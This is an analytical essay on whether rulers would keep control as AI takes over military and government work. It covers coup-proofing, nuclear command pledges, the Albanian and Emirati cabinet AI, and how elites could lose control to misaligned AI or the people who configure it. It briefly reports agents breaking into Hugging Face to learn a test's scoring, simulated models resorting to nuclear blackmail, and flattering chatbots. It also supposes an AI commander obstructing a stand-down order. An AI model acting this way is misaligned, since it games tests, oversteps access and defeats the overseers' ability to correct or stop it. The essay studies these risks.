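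This disagreement doesn't affect the second step of the sceptics' argument, that rulers go to great lengths to keep command. Some have accepted defeats abroad, or a much higher risk of them, rather than depend on one commander they couldn't check.

### What obedient machines would change

In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine points out that an army can hurt a ruler without attempting a coup, by standing aside during an uprising. He argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime and so have little reason to save the old one. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against protesters in Beijing. A court martial sent him to prison for five years, and other officers led his troops into the city. His refusal changed little, but no government can be sure that the next refusal will also be isolated.

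Machines that always obeyed would free rulers from this worry and from most of the restrictions of coup-proofing. In McMahon and Slantchev's example, the ruler could build the army of strength 3 that she needs and prepare for the worst case without tempting anybody to depose her. Rulers would also no longer run out of people they trust. Quinlivan puts Saddam Hussein's tribe at about 0.1% of Iraq's population, or roughly one man aged 20 to 39 for every 7,000 Iraqis. That is too few to form an army, but it could be enough to command one made of machines.

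The ruler would then depend on the machines and their engineers. If the machine army turned on her and fought as well as the general's army, she would survive both the revolt and the outside threat only about 4% of the time. Facing a threat of strength 1, she is safer with the machines than with the reduced human army only if the chance of a revolt is below about 9%. The limit falls to about 2% if she also counts the cost of the larger army, as the model does. She could accept more risk if she were unsure how large the threat was, because the machines would then help her more. These values are only illustrative, but they show that a ruler can lose far more from a disloyal machine army than she gains from a loyal one.

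A ruler could try to coup-proof her machines by buying them from several suppliers, as Davidson et al. recommend. This helps if the systems fail for unrelated reasons, because two forces that each have a 5% chance of turning on her would then both do so only 0.25% of the time. If both run on copies of one model, the chance that both turn on her is still 5%.

Appointing relatives to oversee military AI would work less well than appointing them as commanders did for the Asads in Syria. A cousin can command a tank brigade and notice when his officers start meeting in secret, but he can't tell whether a model has a hidden loyalty unless he is an AI expert. The ruler would need experts she trusts, and very few families or tribes have many AI experts.

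The sceptics are right that a ruler would refuse an open proposal to give an AI system independent command. But the same ruler has strong reasons to buy systems sold as obedient, and may be unable to check whether they are.

### What states have promised about nuclear weapons

Command of armed force includes deciding whether to start or end a war and deciding what to hit during one. A ruler makes the first kind of decision rarely and usually has some time to think. Soldiers may have to make the second kind thousands of times, and a commander who spent one minute on each of 1,000 strikes would need almost 17 hours. Rulers have always delegated most of these targeting decisions, so an AI that chooses targets mostly takes over work that subordinates did.

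Governments have made their clearest promises of human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp call China's agreement a valuable first step. India told the United Nations on 19 October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

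The same governments have been less willing to accept rules that others wrote. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported a December 2025 UN General Assembly resolution calling for exclusively human control of nuclear command. These states objected that its wording was vague and could restrict military development. The article, which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post, adds that Russia, China and the United States discussed an agreement of their own around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026.

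Outsiders can't verify such promises, because satellites can count missile silos but can't inspect software. The promises are still decent evidence of what rulers want, because keeping the launch decision suits them and requires them to give up little. Pravda.Ru also reports that no nuclear power has given AI the authority to launch.

The nearest thing to an exception is the Soviet system Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, which was meant to ensure retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. Under certain conditions it could pass the authority to launch to a lower-ranking operator. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials discuss why Russia needs an automated chain of nuclear command when the United States doesn't. Even Perimeter fits the sceptics' argument fairly well, because Soviet leaders arranged to give up command only if they had already lost it, and they left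 the final decision to a person.

### What the Pentagon allows AI to do in war

American policy on ordinary weapons is looser. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the new text. At present a human starts each action, but the doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own and that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

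A separate policy governs autonomous weapons. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a fuller Spanish version of the Bloomberg report, describes the rule in force in June, which required reviews to ensure that the weapons' design left room for commanders' and operators' judgement. The rule has never required a person to approve every shot. A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the rule.

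Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command on 2 October, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its planners received deadlines exactly two months later. Meanwhile, Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

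The war with Iran is the main American example so far. AI helped to identify targets, and Scharre and Depp describe its role as supporting intelligence analysis and planning. Formally, that leaves people in charge of each strike. Whether they really decided, rather than approving whatever the system proposed, depends on how often they rejected a suggested target and how long they had to consider it. The Pentagon's statement covers neither.

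### Speed and rivalry

The best-documented case of speed forcing soldiers to delegate to machines is older than modern AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries had to protect troops from ballistic missiles that could arrive within minutes. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The batteries engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. They also shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The system had identified the Tornado as a missile, and according to the British inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

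The crews had the formal authority to hold fire but lacked the time and information to use it well. The speed did not reduce the control of the people at the top. George W. Bush and Tony Blair chose to invade, and generals chose where to put the batteries and how much to leave to the software.

Rivalry could also push leaders to give up the final decision, because they may gain by doing so. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when the war would also destroy the country making the threat. If a machine would carry out the threat automatically, the other side can't hope that the leader will back down. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this on more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti. They asked participants to imagine that Russia had attacked Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if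 NATO intervened. Some read that people controlled the strike, and others that an automated system would launch it if it detected NATO forces.

When the threat was automated, members of the public were over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and the politicians surveyed were about 9% more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effect meaningful but moderate, since many participants didn't change their position. The survey was also about an imaginary crisis, so it can show that automation makes a threat more frightening but not that any leader would risk automating one.

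A leader could get much of the benefit of an automated system by falsely claiming to have one. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that states may do this, since an opponent who isn't sure may back down anyway. Bluffing would let a ruler frighten rivals and keep personal command, which the history of coup-proofing would probably lead us to expect. There are also good reasons not to trust a machine with the decision. Pravda.Ru cites King's College London research in which advanced AI models resorted to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95% of simulated crises.

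The evidence so far therefore shows that speed and rivalry have eroded human command over individual strikes, but not over the decision to go to war. An automated strike on the wrong target could, however, start a war that neither government had chosen, and a leader who then tried to stop it might have to switch off systems that were holding back the enemy. Leaders' decisions also depend on what their subordinates tell them. The 2022 pledge covered actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as the decision itself, while the agreement between Biden and Xi mentions only the decision.

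On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had no authority to launch anything, but he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a false alarm. If software had done his job and passed the warning on, the Soviet leader would still have had sole command of his missiles, but with perhaps 20 minutes to decide what to do, based on a false report that the country was under attack.

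## Why rulers would keep the last word in government

Most government decisions have little to do with armed force. Ministers award contracts, appoint judges, set benefit rates and close hospitals, and a bad decision about any of these rarely gets a president overthrown. A ruler who would never let AI command the army might therefore let it run much of the rest of the state. Sceptics of gradual disempowerment need a reason to think the ruler would still want the last word on those decisions.

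### What the right to decide brings a ruler

Patronage is the most obvious reason rulers would keep the last word. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' theory, a ruler who depends on a few supporters keeps them loyal with private rewards, such as contracts and monopolies. An AI system that gave every contract to the best bidder would leave that ruler with much less to hand out. But the ruler needs to overrule the system only when a supporter has an interest in the contract. If a state awards 10,000 contracts a year and 100 of them go to the ruler's friends, AI can choose the winners of the other 9,900.

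Politicians could also get the credit for AI's work. Voters thank the politician who opens a new hospital, and few ask who worked out where to build it. A prime minister could announce a plan written entirely by AI and be as popular as if she had written it herself.

Rulers also fear that anyone who decides on their behalf will build a following. Cardinal Mazarin governed France as chief minister while Louis XIV was young. When Mazarin died in 1661, the king announced that he would govern without a chief minister and told officials to sign nothing without his order, not even a passport. An AI system has no relatives to promote, so it may look like a safer deputy than a human minister. But the people who configure it do have followers, which gives a ruler a reason to keep the right to replace it.

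Rulers have reason to keep the power to step in, even if they don't make most of the decisions, because it lets them hand out patronage, claim credit and guard against rivals.

### Deciding for its own sake

People may also want to make decisions themselves even when they gain nothing by it. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening tested this in *The Lure of Authority* (2013) with a game based on Aghion and Tirole's model of principals and agents. Their 504 subjects were mostly students at two universities in Zurich, and a typical session lasted an hour and paid 33.5 Swiss francs, about \$35.

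Each principal and agent saw 36 cards on a screen. One card, face up, paid both of them a small amount. Among the 35 face-down cards, one was best for the principal, another was best for the agent and the rest paid nothing. Both players could spend points on a chance of learning where the good cards were. Before that, the principal could give the agent the right to choose the card, and she could not take it back. Each player played ten rounds, with a new partner each time.

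Each player's favourite card paid that player 40 points. In some versions of the game, the agent's favourite also paid the principal 35 points, and the principal did best to give the agent the right to choose, because the agent then had more reason to search and she could spend less on searching herself. Delegating raised her predicted profit from 23.3 points to 24.0 in one version and to 25.6 in another. Yet principals delegated in only about 40% of the cases in which it would have raised their expected income. Delegating would usually have paid even on their own stated guesses about the agents' effort, so their reluctance wasn't due to expecting lazy agents.

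Fehr and colleagues trace much of this reluctance to a dislike of being overruled. Some principals delegated, found the best card, and then saw the agent choose a different one. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had known nothing, even though the agent's card paid both groups the same. In a control version, principals could not learn anything after delegating, so they could not be overruled. They delegated more often in this version, although delegating was less profitable.

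This suggests that a ruler would resent an AI system that rejected his own plan, but might not mind one that decided matters he had no opinion on. As AI takes over more of the details of government, such matters will become more common.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tried to measure how much people value the right to decide for its own sake. Each principal first stated the least effort she would accept from an agent before letting him decide. Her answer identified two gambles she considered equally good, one in which she made the decision and one in which the agent did. She then put a price on gambles with the same odds and payoffs but no decision attached. Most principals put a higher price on the gamble they had demanded in exchange for giving up the decision. On average, the price was about a sixth higher, as if someone would give up a decision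 worth 100 francs only for a gamble worth 117.

*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), a later experiment in France and Japan, tested three possible motives for wanting control: power over others, independence from others and self-reliance. Subjects in both countries valued control for its own sake, but only the desire for self-reliance had a significant effect on how much they valued it. This slightly weakens the sceptics' case, because they tend to imagine rulers who enjoy power. A ruler who mainly wants to rely on himself might be content to leave decisions to an AI system that he regards as his own tool.

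People seem to feel much the same about AI agents. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI, each of whom judged nine of 45 everyday or work situations. In their written answers, they often wanted AI to do much of the work while a person stayed involved, kept watch or had the final say. They were more willing to automate a task if they trusted the agent or expected to save money, and less willing if they expected to lose some personal fulfilment. But the situations were imaginary, and people often give up more control for convenience than they say they will.

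### From students to heads of government

The laboratory results are good evidence that some people value making decisions for its own sake. The principals had no supporters to reward, voters to impress or rivals to fear, yet they still paid to keep the right to decide. Politicians have spent years competing for that right, so they probably value it more than the average student does. Fehr and colleagues argue that this preference strengthens the case for term limits.

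The results are much weaker evidence about how large a sacrifice a ruler would make. In the version of the game that most favoured delegation, the predicted gain from delegating was about 10%. Players didn't search exactly as the theory predicted, so real gains could differ. But no player faced a choice like that of the ruler described earlier, who understands one matter in 20. That ruler gets more than 17 times as much by following a well-matched AI system as by ignoring it, so a premium of a sixth would not come close to changing the choice.

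But a ruler who refuses to give up the right to decide can still follow the AI system's advice, as people did in the laboratory. Principals who had kept the right but learned nothing about the cards almost always approved whatever the agent recommended. When they knew the best card, they chose it every time.

Contrary to the theory, players who had the right to choose searched considerably harder than was profitable, and this didn't fade over the ten rounds. Depending on the version of the experiment, between 30% and 50% of players without that right made no effort at all. A ruler who keeps formal authority may therefore stay better informed than a purely calculating ruler would, and one who gives it away may soon stop paying attention.

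### Reasons to let someone else decide

Politicians sometimes give decisions away deliberately, most often when the decision will make them unpopular. From 1988, the United States Congress let independent commissions draw up lists of military bases to close. Members could reject a whole list but not remove their own district's base from it, so they could protest a closure they had made possible. In a 2012 experiment, the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher found that when someone delegated an unfair choice, the people it harmed mostly punished the delegate.

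AI could offer similar cover. In experiments published in 2025, the behavioural scientist Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die roll they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the roll themselves. Only 12% to 16% were honest when an AI system reported for them and they could set it a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit. A minister who wants to cut disability payments might likewise ask AI to "reduce waste" and avoid finding out how. That weakens control, because the minister benefits from giving vague orders and not checking the results.

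Blaming a machine will work only if the public accepts the excuse. Voters may instead blame the minister who bought the system, and software is hard to punish in place of a person.

Rulers may also lack the time to examine every decision. Suppose a prime minister has 3,000 working hours a year to settle 10,000 matters, or 18 minutes for each. If AI helps ministries prepare ten times as many proposals, she has less than two minutes for each. She can leave most of them alone, approve them in batches, or let officials issue them under a general permission that she can withdraw.

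Trust in a better-informed adviser might seem to be the strongest reason of all. The economist Wouter Dessein, whose work Park discusses, showed in 2002 that it pays to hand over a decision when the adviser's preferences are close enough to one's own. But much of the gain from delegating in Fehr and colleagues' game came from the agent's extra effort, which an AI system that prepares proposals equally well either way would not add. The ruler in the earlier example, who understands 5% of matters and has a well-matched AI system that understands 95%, gets about $0.862B$ by keeping the right and signing, where $B$ is the value of the ruler's favourite project. Giving the right away yields

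$$0.95 \times 0.9B + 0.05 \times 0.05B \approx 0.858B,$$

because the AI system now overrules the ruler even on matters the ruler understands. The difference is tiny, but it favours keeping the right, and it grows if the system is a poor match. Trust alone therefore gives the ruler a reason to sign nearly everything and no reason to give up the signature. Only the time that signing takes, or the wish to escape blame, favours going further.

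### Albania's AI minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appeared to go much further in September 2025, when he presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and said it would manage and award all government tenders. Rulers often use government contracts to reward supporters, so he seemed to be giving up one of his most valuable powers.

Diella started as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* says the government didn't plan to leave procurement exclusively to it. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, citing the Spanish newspaper El País, reports that Rama said Diella would not govern or take final decisions. He described its job as processing data and giving very fast answers. On that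 description, Diella advises on tenders and may prepare the paperwork, but people still decide who gets the contract.

Rama had reasons to make the appointment sound bolder than it was. He had promised to bring Albania into the European Union by 2030, and the EU wanted the country to deal with corruption first. Appointing a supposedly incorruptible minister let him take credit for reform and imply that he would not be to blame for future contracts. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer.

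Two months after Diella's appointment, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors sought the suspension of Deputy Prime Minister Belinda Balluku, whom they accused of breaking equal-treatment rules in public tenders. They also had Mirlinda Karçanaj, the director of the agency that built Diella, and her deputy put under house arrest. The wider case includes allegations that tenders were rigged and that a businessman was kidnapped to make him withdraw from one. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement, which no court had established.

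The arrests show how little Diella's title of minister revealed about who controlled procurement, though they don't show that Diella itself chose a winner badly. In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. In this case, the best answer is the officials and politicians who ran Diella. Rama was also blamed, and by early 2026 he was defending Balluku against the prosecutors while opposition parties protested against him.

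### AI in the Emirati cabinet

The United Arab Emirates has gone further in practice. In April 2026 its government set out to move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, for "more autonomous execution and decision-making", according to *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026), from the state news agency WAM. A council of ministers oversees the change and sends recommendations on policies and laws to the cabinet, which decides.

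On 2 September the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, launched the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 AI assistants that work around the clock to analyse policies and laws, estimate their effects, make recommendations and follow up on decisions. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) reports that the cabinet also approved a system "to issue decisions, within a governed framework" with the help of AI agents. In November the cabinet approved FedAI, a platform that The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) describes as part of a plan to use AI across government services.

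The assistants advise ministers. In WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), specialists from a government training programme insist that the assistants will not replace ministers' judgement or accountability, though one expects AI to help carry out decisions as well. The role of the system for issuing decisions is less clear. Its "governed framework" could mean that AI drafts each decision and a minister signs it, or that AI issues some decisions under rules that ministers approved once. The second arrangement fits the system's stated purpose better, which is to keep work going and decide quickly. The plan for half of all services explicitly includes decisions, but presumably mostly routine ones, such as permits.

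Even as an adviser, AI could gain a lot of influence. An assistant that assesses a proposed law, recommends a version and monitors the results has a part in everything except the vote. Ministers may still catch its mistakes by comparing its work with advice from their civil servants, but this will be harder if the civil servants use the same assistant.

### The right to decide and the habit of deciding

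Rulers will probably keep the right to decide but mostly stop making decisions themselves. Patronage, credit, fear of rivals and pride all give them reasons to keep the right, and they lose almost nothing by keeping it if the AI system is diligent. Heavy workloads and trust in the AI both lead them to decide less themselves. The students in Zurich behaved this way when they had no information, and the two governments that have most heavily publicized AI at cabinet level both say that people have the final say. Those statements are weak evidence of how decisions are actually made, since no minister would admit to signing papers unread, but they are decent evidence that rulers don't want to be seen giving up the right to decide.

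The main exception is that politicians may give up the final say to avoid blame, though they tend to keep a way to take it back. Congress, for example, could have repealed the law that created the base-closure commissions. When Britain's government let the Bank of England set interest rates in 1997, it kept the power to choose the inflation target and to overrule the bank in an emergency.

Rulers are also likely to keep the last word in the few areas their hold on office depends on. Someone in Rama's position might happily leave school timetables and driving licences to AI but still want to see who is bidding for a motorway contract.

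## How the few could lose control in their turn

A ruler who checks only the contracts and appointments that keep him in office has given up control of nearly everything else. A few such rulers could later lose their remaining control to someone or something that worked for them, though sceptics of gradual disempowerment usually treat their rule as the point where the process stops.

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he expects the slow weakening of people's ties to the state to end in a coup or a cartel, perhaps after machines have taken over much of the military's work. The slow phase matters because it removes the people who could tell a real president from an impostor. Today, someone who announces on the radio that he has taken power still has to convince the army, and a listener who doubts him can phone a soldier and ask. If a handful of administrators controlled a robot army, the listener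 would have no soldier to ask, and Duvenaud thinks only a "naked show of force" would settle who was in charge.

Such a coup would concentrate power, as the sceptics expect. But the winners would still depend on the machines and passwords they had used to seize it, so anyone else who got hold of those could overthrow them just as fast.

### Removal by insiders

The people closest to dictators have been by far the most dangerous to them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional process, such as an election or a hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of them fell.

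| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls all 205 removals by insiders coups, even those in which no soldiers took part, such as Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Bove and Rivera also conclude in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies* that insiders are the main threat to autocrats. The table leaves out leaders who died in office or left according to the rules. Roughly two thirds of the dictators in Svolik's data lost power by non-constitutional means, so insiders removed somewhat under half of the total.

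In all 205 cases, other people took over. The figures are good evidence that rulers can lose power to those they rely on, but they don't show whether machines could end human rule.

Some leaders become so strong that their allies can no longer threaten them. Svolik calls them established autocrats and finds that their rule usually ends for reasons unconnected with their inner circle. A stroke killed Stalin, an invasion brought down Saddam Hussein, and an uprising overthrew Muammar Gaddafi. Such rulers are rare because allies who notice a leader grabbing power can still remove him before he becomes established. AI would probably make them more common. A ruler with loyal automated police would need few allies and have little to fear from an uprising, so the remaining threats to his rule would be foreign powers, old age and the machines themselves.

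### Guards and stewards

The Praetorian Guard protected Rome's emperors and was the strongest force in the capital. On 28 March 193 a few hundred of its soldiers killed the emperor Pertinax, who had reigned for 87 days and had tried to tighten their discipline. The guard then took bids for the throne. Pertinax's father-in-law offered each soldier 20,000 sesterces, and a rich senator, Didius Julianus, won with 25,000, which was several years' pay. Julianus reigned for about two months. Septimius Severus marched on Rome with legions from the Danube, disbanded the guard and replaced it with his own men.

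In the ninth century the Abbasid caliphs, who ruled much of the Islamic world, recruited a guard of Turkish soldiers, many of them bought as slaves. The caliph al-Mu'tasim wanted troops with no ties to the factions in Baghdad. In December 861 Turkish officers killed his son, the caliph al-Mutawakkil, who had moved to confiscate one of their commanders' estates and had fallen out with his own heir. Four more caliphs reigned over the next nine years. The soldiers deposed or killed at least three of them, including al-Mu'tazz, who couldn't pay them. The dynasty kept its title in Baghdad until 1258, though for much of that time other men ruled in its name.

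Among the Franks, the mayor of the palace began as the manager of the king's household. Several kings of the Merovingian dynasty inherited the throne as children, and the mayors governed for them. When one king died in 737, the mayor Charles Martel left the throne empty until his own death four years later. His sons put another Merovingian, Childeric III, on the throne. One of the sons, Pippin, later asked the pope whether a man without power should have the title of king. The pope said no, and in 751 Pippin took the crown and sent Childeric to a monastery.

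Osman II became Ottoman sultan in 1618, when he was 13. He blamed the failure of a campaign against Poland on the Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry. In May 1622 word spread that his planned pilgrimage to Mecca was a pretext for raising a new army in Anatolia and Syria to replace them. The Janissaries and the household cavalry rebelled, put his uncle Mustafa back on the throne, and killed Osman. Officials had deposed Mustafa four years earlier as mentally unfit. No sultan got rid of the Janissaries until 1826, when Mahmud II destroyed the corps with artillery troops he had spent years building up.

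### What the servants had over their masters

These rulers could not dismiss the people who threatened them because they had nobody to replace them with. Severus could dismiss the Praetorians because he arrived with replacements, but Osman's plan to replace the Janissaries leaked before he had any.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how AI could create the same dependence without anyone intending it. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Hendrycks and his co-authors expect competition to make companies and armies rely on AI. They add that AI-run operations would move so fast that only more AI could keep up. They expect authority to slip away through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", and they compare AI to the electricity grid, which no country could switch off without immense losses.

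The comparison also shows a gap in the argument, because everyone depends on the grid without taking orders from it. A ruler who depends on a system loses control only if someone exploits that dependence, or if the system goes wrong in a way the ruler can't correct without switching it off.

The guards exploited it by making demands, and each concession made the next harder to refuse. Let $r$ be both the share of power a ruler holds and his chance of winning an open fight with his guards. They demand a tenth of his power. If he gives in, he keeps $0.9r$. If he refuses, he keeps all of $r$ with probability $r$ and otherwise loses everything, so he should refuse only if

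$$r^2 > 0.9\,r, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad r > 0.9.$$

A ruler who starts with 0.95 should refuse. If he gives in once, perhaps because he is new to the throne, he drops to 0.855, and from then on giving in is always the better choice. After ten more demands he has about 0.3. The model applies only to a ruler who considers each demand as it comes, since one who foresaw the later demands would resist much sooner.

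Svolik describes the same process in dictatorships, where the dictator gains power at his allies' expense. The allies aren't sure that a rebellion would succeed, so they let him take a little more power, and after several rounds they can no longer stop him.

Even if an AI system had no aims of its own, a ruler could lose bargaining power with each function handed over to AI. A state that has automated its tax office and courts finds it harder to object to the supplier's terms for automating the police. But the supplier is a company, so the gain would go to its owners and staff rather than to the AI.

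Servants also decide what a ruler hears. Einhard, a courtier of Pippin's descendants, wrote that the last Merovingian kings gave foreign ambassadors the answers their mayors had taught them. He had strong reason to make them look useless, but child kings must have relied on such coaching. Even a ruler with real power may not hear the truth. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, so he can't know how much support he has.

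Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu made the mistake that the dilemma predicts. After riots in Timișoara in December 1989, his government called a rally in Bucharest so that he could condemn them. About 100,000 people came and told him to resign. He probably would not have assembled that crowd if he had known what it thought of him. According to Svolik, Ceaușescu offered higher salaries and then sent in the security forces, but protests spread and the army stopped using force. Within three days he was under arrest, and after a summary trial soldiers shot him and his wife.

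AI could ease the ruler's dilemma, because an AI adviser has no career or family to protect and could give him bad news that ministers would hold back. But it might flatter him instead, as some chatbots flatter their users. And if his police reports, opinion surveys and economic forecasts all come from copies of one model, he loses the old remedy of checking frightened informants against one another.

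### Servants without ambitions

All these guards and stewards wanted something for themselves. The Praetorians wanted money, the Janissaries wanted to keep their positions, and Pippin wanted a crown. An AI system that wanted nothing beyond its task would have let Osman raise his new army, and would have helped him plan the recruitment if asked.

The pattern of palace guards turning on their rulers could then repeat itself in two ways. AI systems might have aims of their own after all, in which case the ruler would lose power to misaligned AI. Or the people who configure the systems might use them against the ruler, and one small group would replace another. The reduction argument covers both outcomes, so the history of palace guards does little to weaken the sceptics' case.

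The argument depends heavily on the phrase "nothing beyond its task". The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have done so mainly to learn how a test was scored. An AI commander whose task is to keep an army ready might likewise obstruct an order to stand it down. Davidson would rightly call that misalignment, but it requires far less than a guard's ambition.

If neither misaligned AI nor a rival group of humans took control from the few, they would lose it only by giving it up. They might sell it, come to believe that AI deserves it, or leave it to people who can't use it.

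### A hundred good years

One way a ruler could sell control is Krueger's bargain, a century of wealth and power followed by AI control. Whether anyone would accept depends largely on how much they care about the years after the handover. Economists measure this with a discount rate, the percentage by which income loses value to someone for each year they have to wait for it. The table assumes that the bargain raises the ruler's income for 100 years and leaves nothing afterwards.

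| Yearly discount rate | Share of all future value that lies beyond year 100 | Rise in income that makes the bargain worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 37% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 90% | about 950% |

A ruler as impatient as an ordinary investor would give up control of the distant future for slightly more income, but one who cares almost equally about every century would want more than ten times the income in exchange.

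Davidson expects most people in power to be patient. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* he argues that they will know they have long lives ahead, that few will accept death at the end of the bargain, and that people whose lives are already excellent should become more cautious. Some rulers do seem to think about living longer. In September 2025 an open microphone at a parade in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin's interpreter talking about organ transplants and immortality, and Xi Jinping mentioning predictions that people might live to 150 this century. Putin and Xi were both 72. But a leader who expects to die at 90 has no selfish reason to refuse a bargain that ends in a hundred years.

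Some kings have made similar arrangements, willing their kingdoms to a stronger power. In 155 BC Ptolemy, the king of Cyrene in North Africa, published a will that left his kingdom to Rome if he died without an heir. He had accused his brother of trying to kill him, and the will meant that his brother would gain nothing from his death. Attalus III of Pergamon, who had no children, left his kingdom to Rome when he died in 133 BC, and the Romans took it. Rulers with heirs usually behave differently. Hafez al-Asad, for example, spent his last years eliminating people who might have challenged his son's succession.

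Ptolemy later became king of Egypt and had heirs, and his will never took effect. Krueger's bargain has the same weakness, since a ruler in the 99th year would want to cancel it. Davidson said he was a bit confused about why people could never rein AI back in if it wasn't seeking power. The bargain would hold only if the ruler had died or had already given up the means to break it, for instance by letting AI run the army. An AI that enforced the deal against its owner's wishes would be very hard to distinguish from a power-seeking one, even if the owner had originally agreed to the deal.

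The few would more plausibly lose control through a gamble than through a contract. Davidson imagines groups that would each accept a 1% higher chance of catastrophe after 20 years in return for a 5% gain in status during those years. If 50 groups made that trade and the risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 39%, even though no group's choice looked reckless to it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear much larger gambles. They think officials who are afraid of losing an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Their view of officials is a prediction, but several developers already say that their work could end in catastrophe and continue it anyway.

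Gambling in this way usually means deploying AI that might be misaligned, so the reduction argument still applies to most of these cases. It does not apply when an owner knowingly chooses an AI successor with different aims because it performs better.

### Rulers who believe in AI successors

In his comments on *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Krueger wrote that the most concerning possibility is that people come to think it good to give AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. Successionism already has prominent supporters. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for an inevitable succession from humanity to AI and should not fear it. By Elon Musk's account of a private argument, Google co-founder Larry Page called him a speciesist for putting humans first. Heads of government show little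 sign of holding such views.

A ruler could act on successionist ideas without welcoming human extinction. One commenter on Davidson's notes expected that any given oligarch or government would prefer at least one version of these ideas to letting people go on using a lot of land and energy. A government might upload everyone, replacing their bodies with computer simulations of their minds, to save money and abolish extreme suffering. Or it might fund a new race of AI systems modelled on the best of humanity. Davidson replied that the commenter might not appreciate how little it would cost to keep everyone now alive and let each person have eight babies, though he accepted that stricter limits would be necessary later. If he is right, the savings would be trivial, so a ruler would have to actively want to replace people.

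Could AI-made culture produce that wish? Kulveit again pointed to Musk, saying that the world's richest man often has ideas that are bad for him. Davidson answered that such ideas generally reduce their holder's power, and that one which left Musk addicted to his phone would not spread for long. This is a fair reply about ideas that do harm quickly, because competition would weed out a ruler who neglects his state. But a belief that AI should inherit the world in 80 years does a ruler no harm in the meantime, and competition might favour him if the belief makes him deploy AI faster than his more hesitant rivals.

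People can make the same choices without any theory of succession. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes developers who feel patriotic about advanced AI and want their nation to get it first. It argues that they partly delude themselves about how much control they have over the process, and even about who "we" are when they assume AI will be aligned with us. This is one observer's impression and isn't based on a survey.

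Few rulers have given up power because they believed they should. One who did was King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan, who ordered a democratic constitution that few of his subjects had asked for and handed the throne to his son in 2006. The country held its first parliamentary elections in 2008. The king gave power to his own people, who could write to him if they disliked the result.

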